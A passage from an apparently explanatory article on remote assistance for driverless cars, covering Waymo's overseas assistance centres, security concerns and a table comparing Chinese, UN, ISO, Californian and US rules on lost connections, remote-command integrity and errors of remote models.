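
Distance adds delay, but the median is only 100 milliseconds longer for Waymo's foreign centres than for its domestic ones, which matters little for advice that takes seconds. Moving Waymo's staff to California would not have shortened the queue of requests during the San Francisco blackout, which Tesla also cited. Waymo has about 3,000 cars and roughly one assistant for every 43 of them. Shanghai requires at least one safety officer for every three cars, although these officers have a different job from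 Waymo's assistants.

Markey's security concern is harder to dismiss, because a government can more easily vet staff, inspect offices and prosecute intruders on its own territory. But a stolen login can be used from anywhere, so domestic staff's accounts need strict limits too.

Existing standards for remote assistance leave most of the details to companies. A 2025 ISO standard for remote support of low-speed automated vehicles on fixed routes specifies what data the vehicle and the support centre exchange, but not the communication protocol. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026) offers guidance on training and assessing human assistants. An operator that replaced those assistants with a language model would need different tests.

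### Coverage compared

In this table, "indirectly" means that a general duty applies without a specific requirement.

| Rule | Force and scope | Lost connection | Integrity of remote commands | Errors of a remote model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB 44721-2026 | Binding in China from July 2027, for Level 3 and 4 road vehicles | Explicit in the June draft, unconfirmed in the final text | Mainly a matter for GB 44495 | Indirectly, by comparison with an attentive driver |
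| GB 44495-2024 | Binding in China for new vehicle types | Not its main subject | Yes | No |
| China's 5G standards | Voluntary, for networks | Network quality only | Communication security | No |
| UN Regulation 155 | Binding in the EU and other countries that apply it, for road vehicles | Attacks and server failures, but no set manoeuvre | Yes | Only when an attack causes them |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Voluntary, for road vehicles | As a risk to assess, if an attack causes it | As a risk to assess | Only when an attack causes them |
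| UN Regulation 185 and global regulation 26 | Depends on adoption by each country, for automated road vehicles | Indirectly, through the safety case | Mainly a matter for Regulation 155 | Indirectly, through the safety case |
| California's 2018 permit rules | Condition of a permit, for driverless cars | Link required for driverless tests | Company certifies its defences | Indirectly |
| US Part 107 | Binding, for small drones | Yes, but no set response | Indirectly | Indirectly, through the pilot |
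| Allied guidance on operational technology | Advice, for critical infrastructure | Recommends a safe fallback when AI fails | General security advice | Advises against safety decisions by language models |
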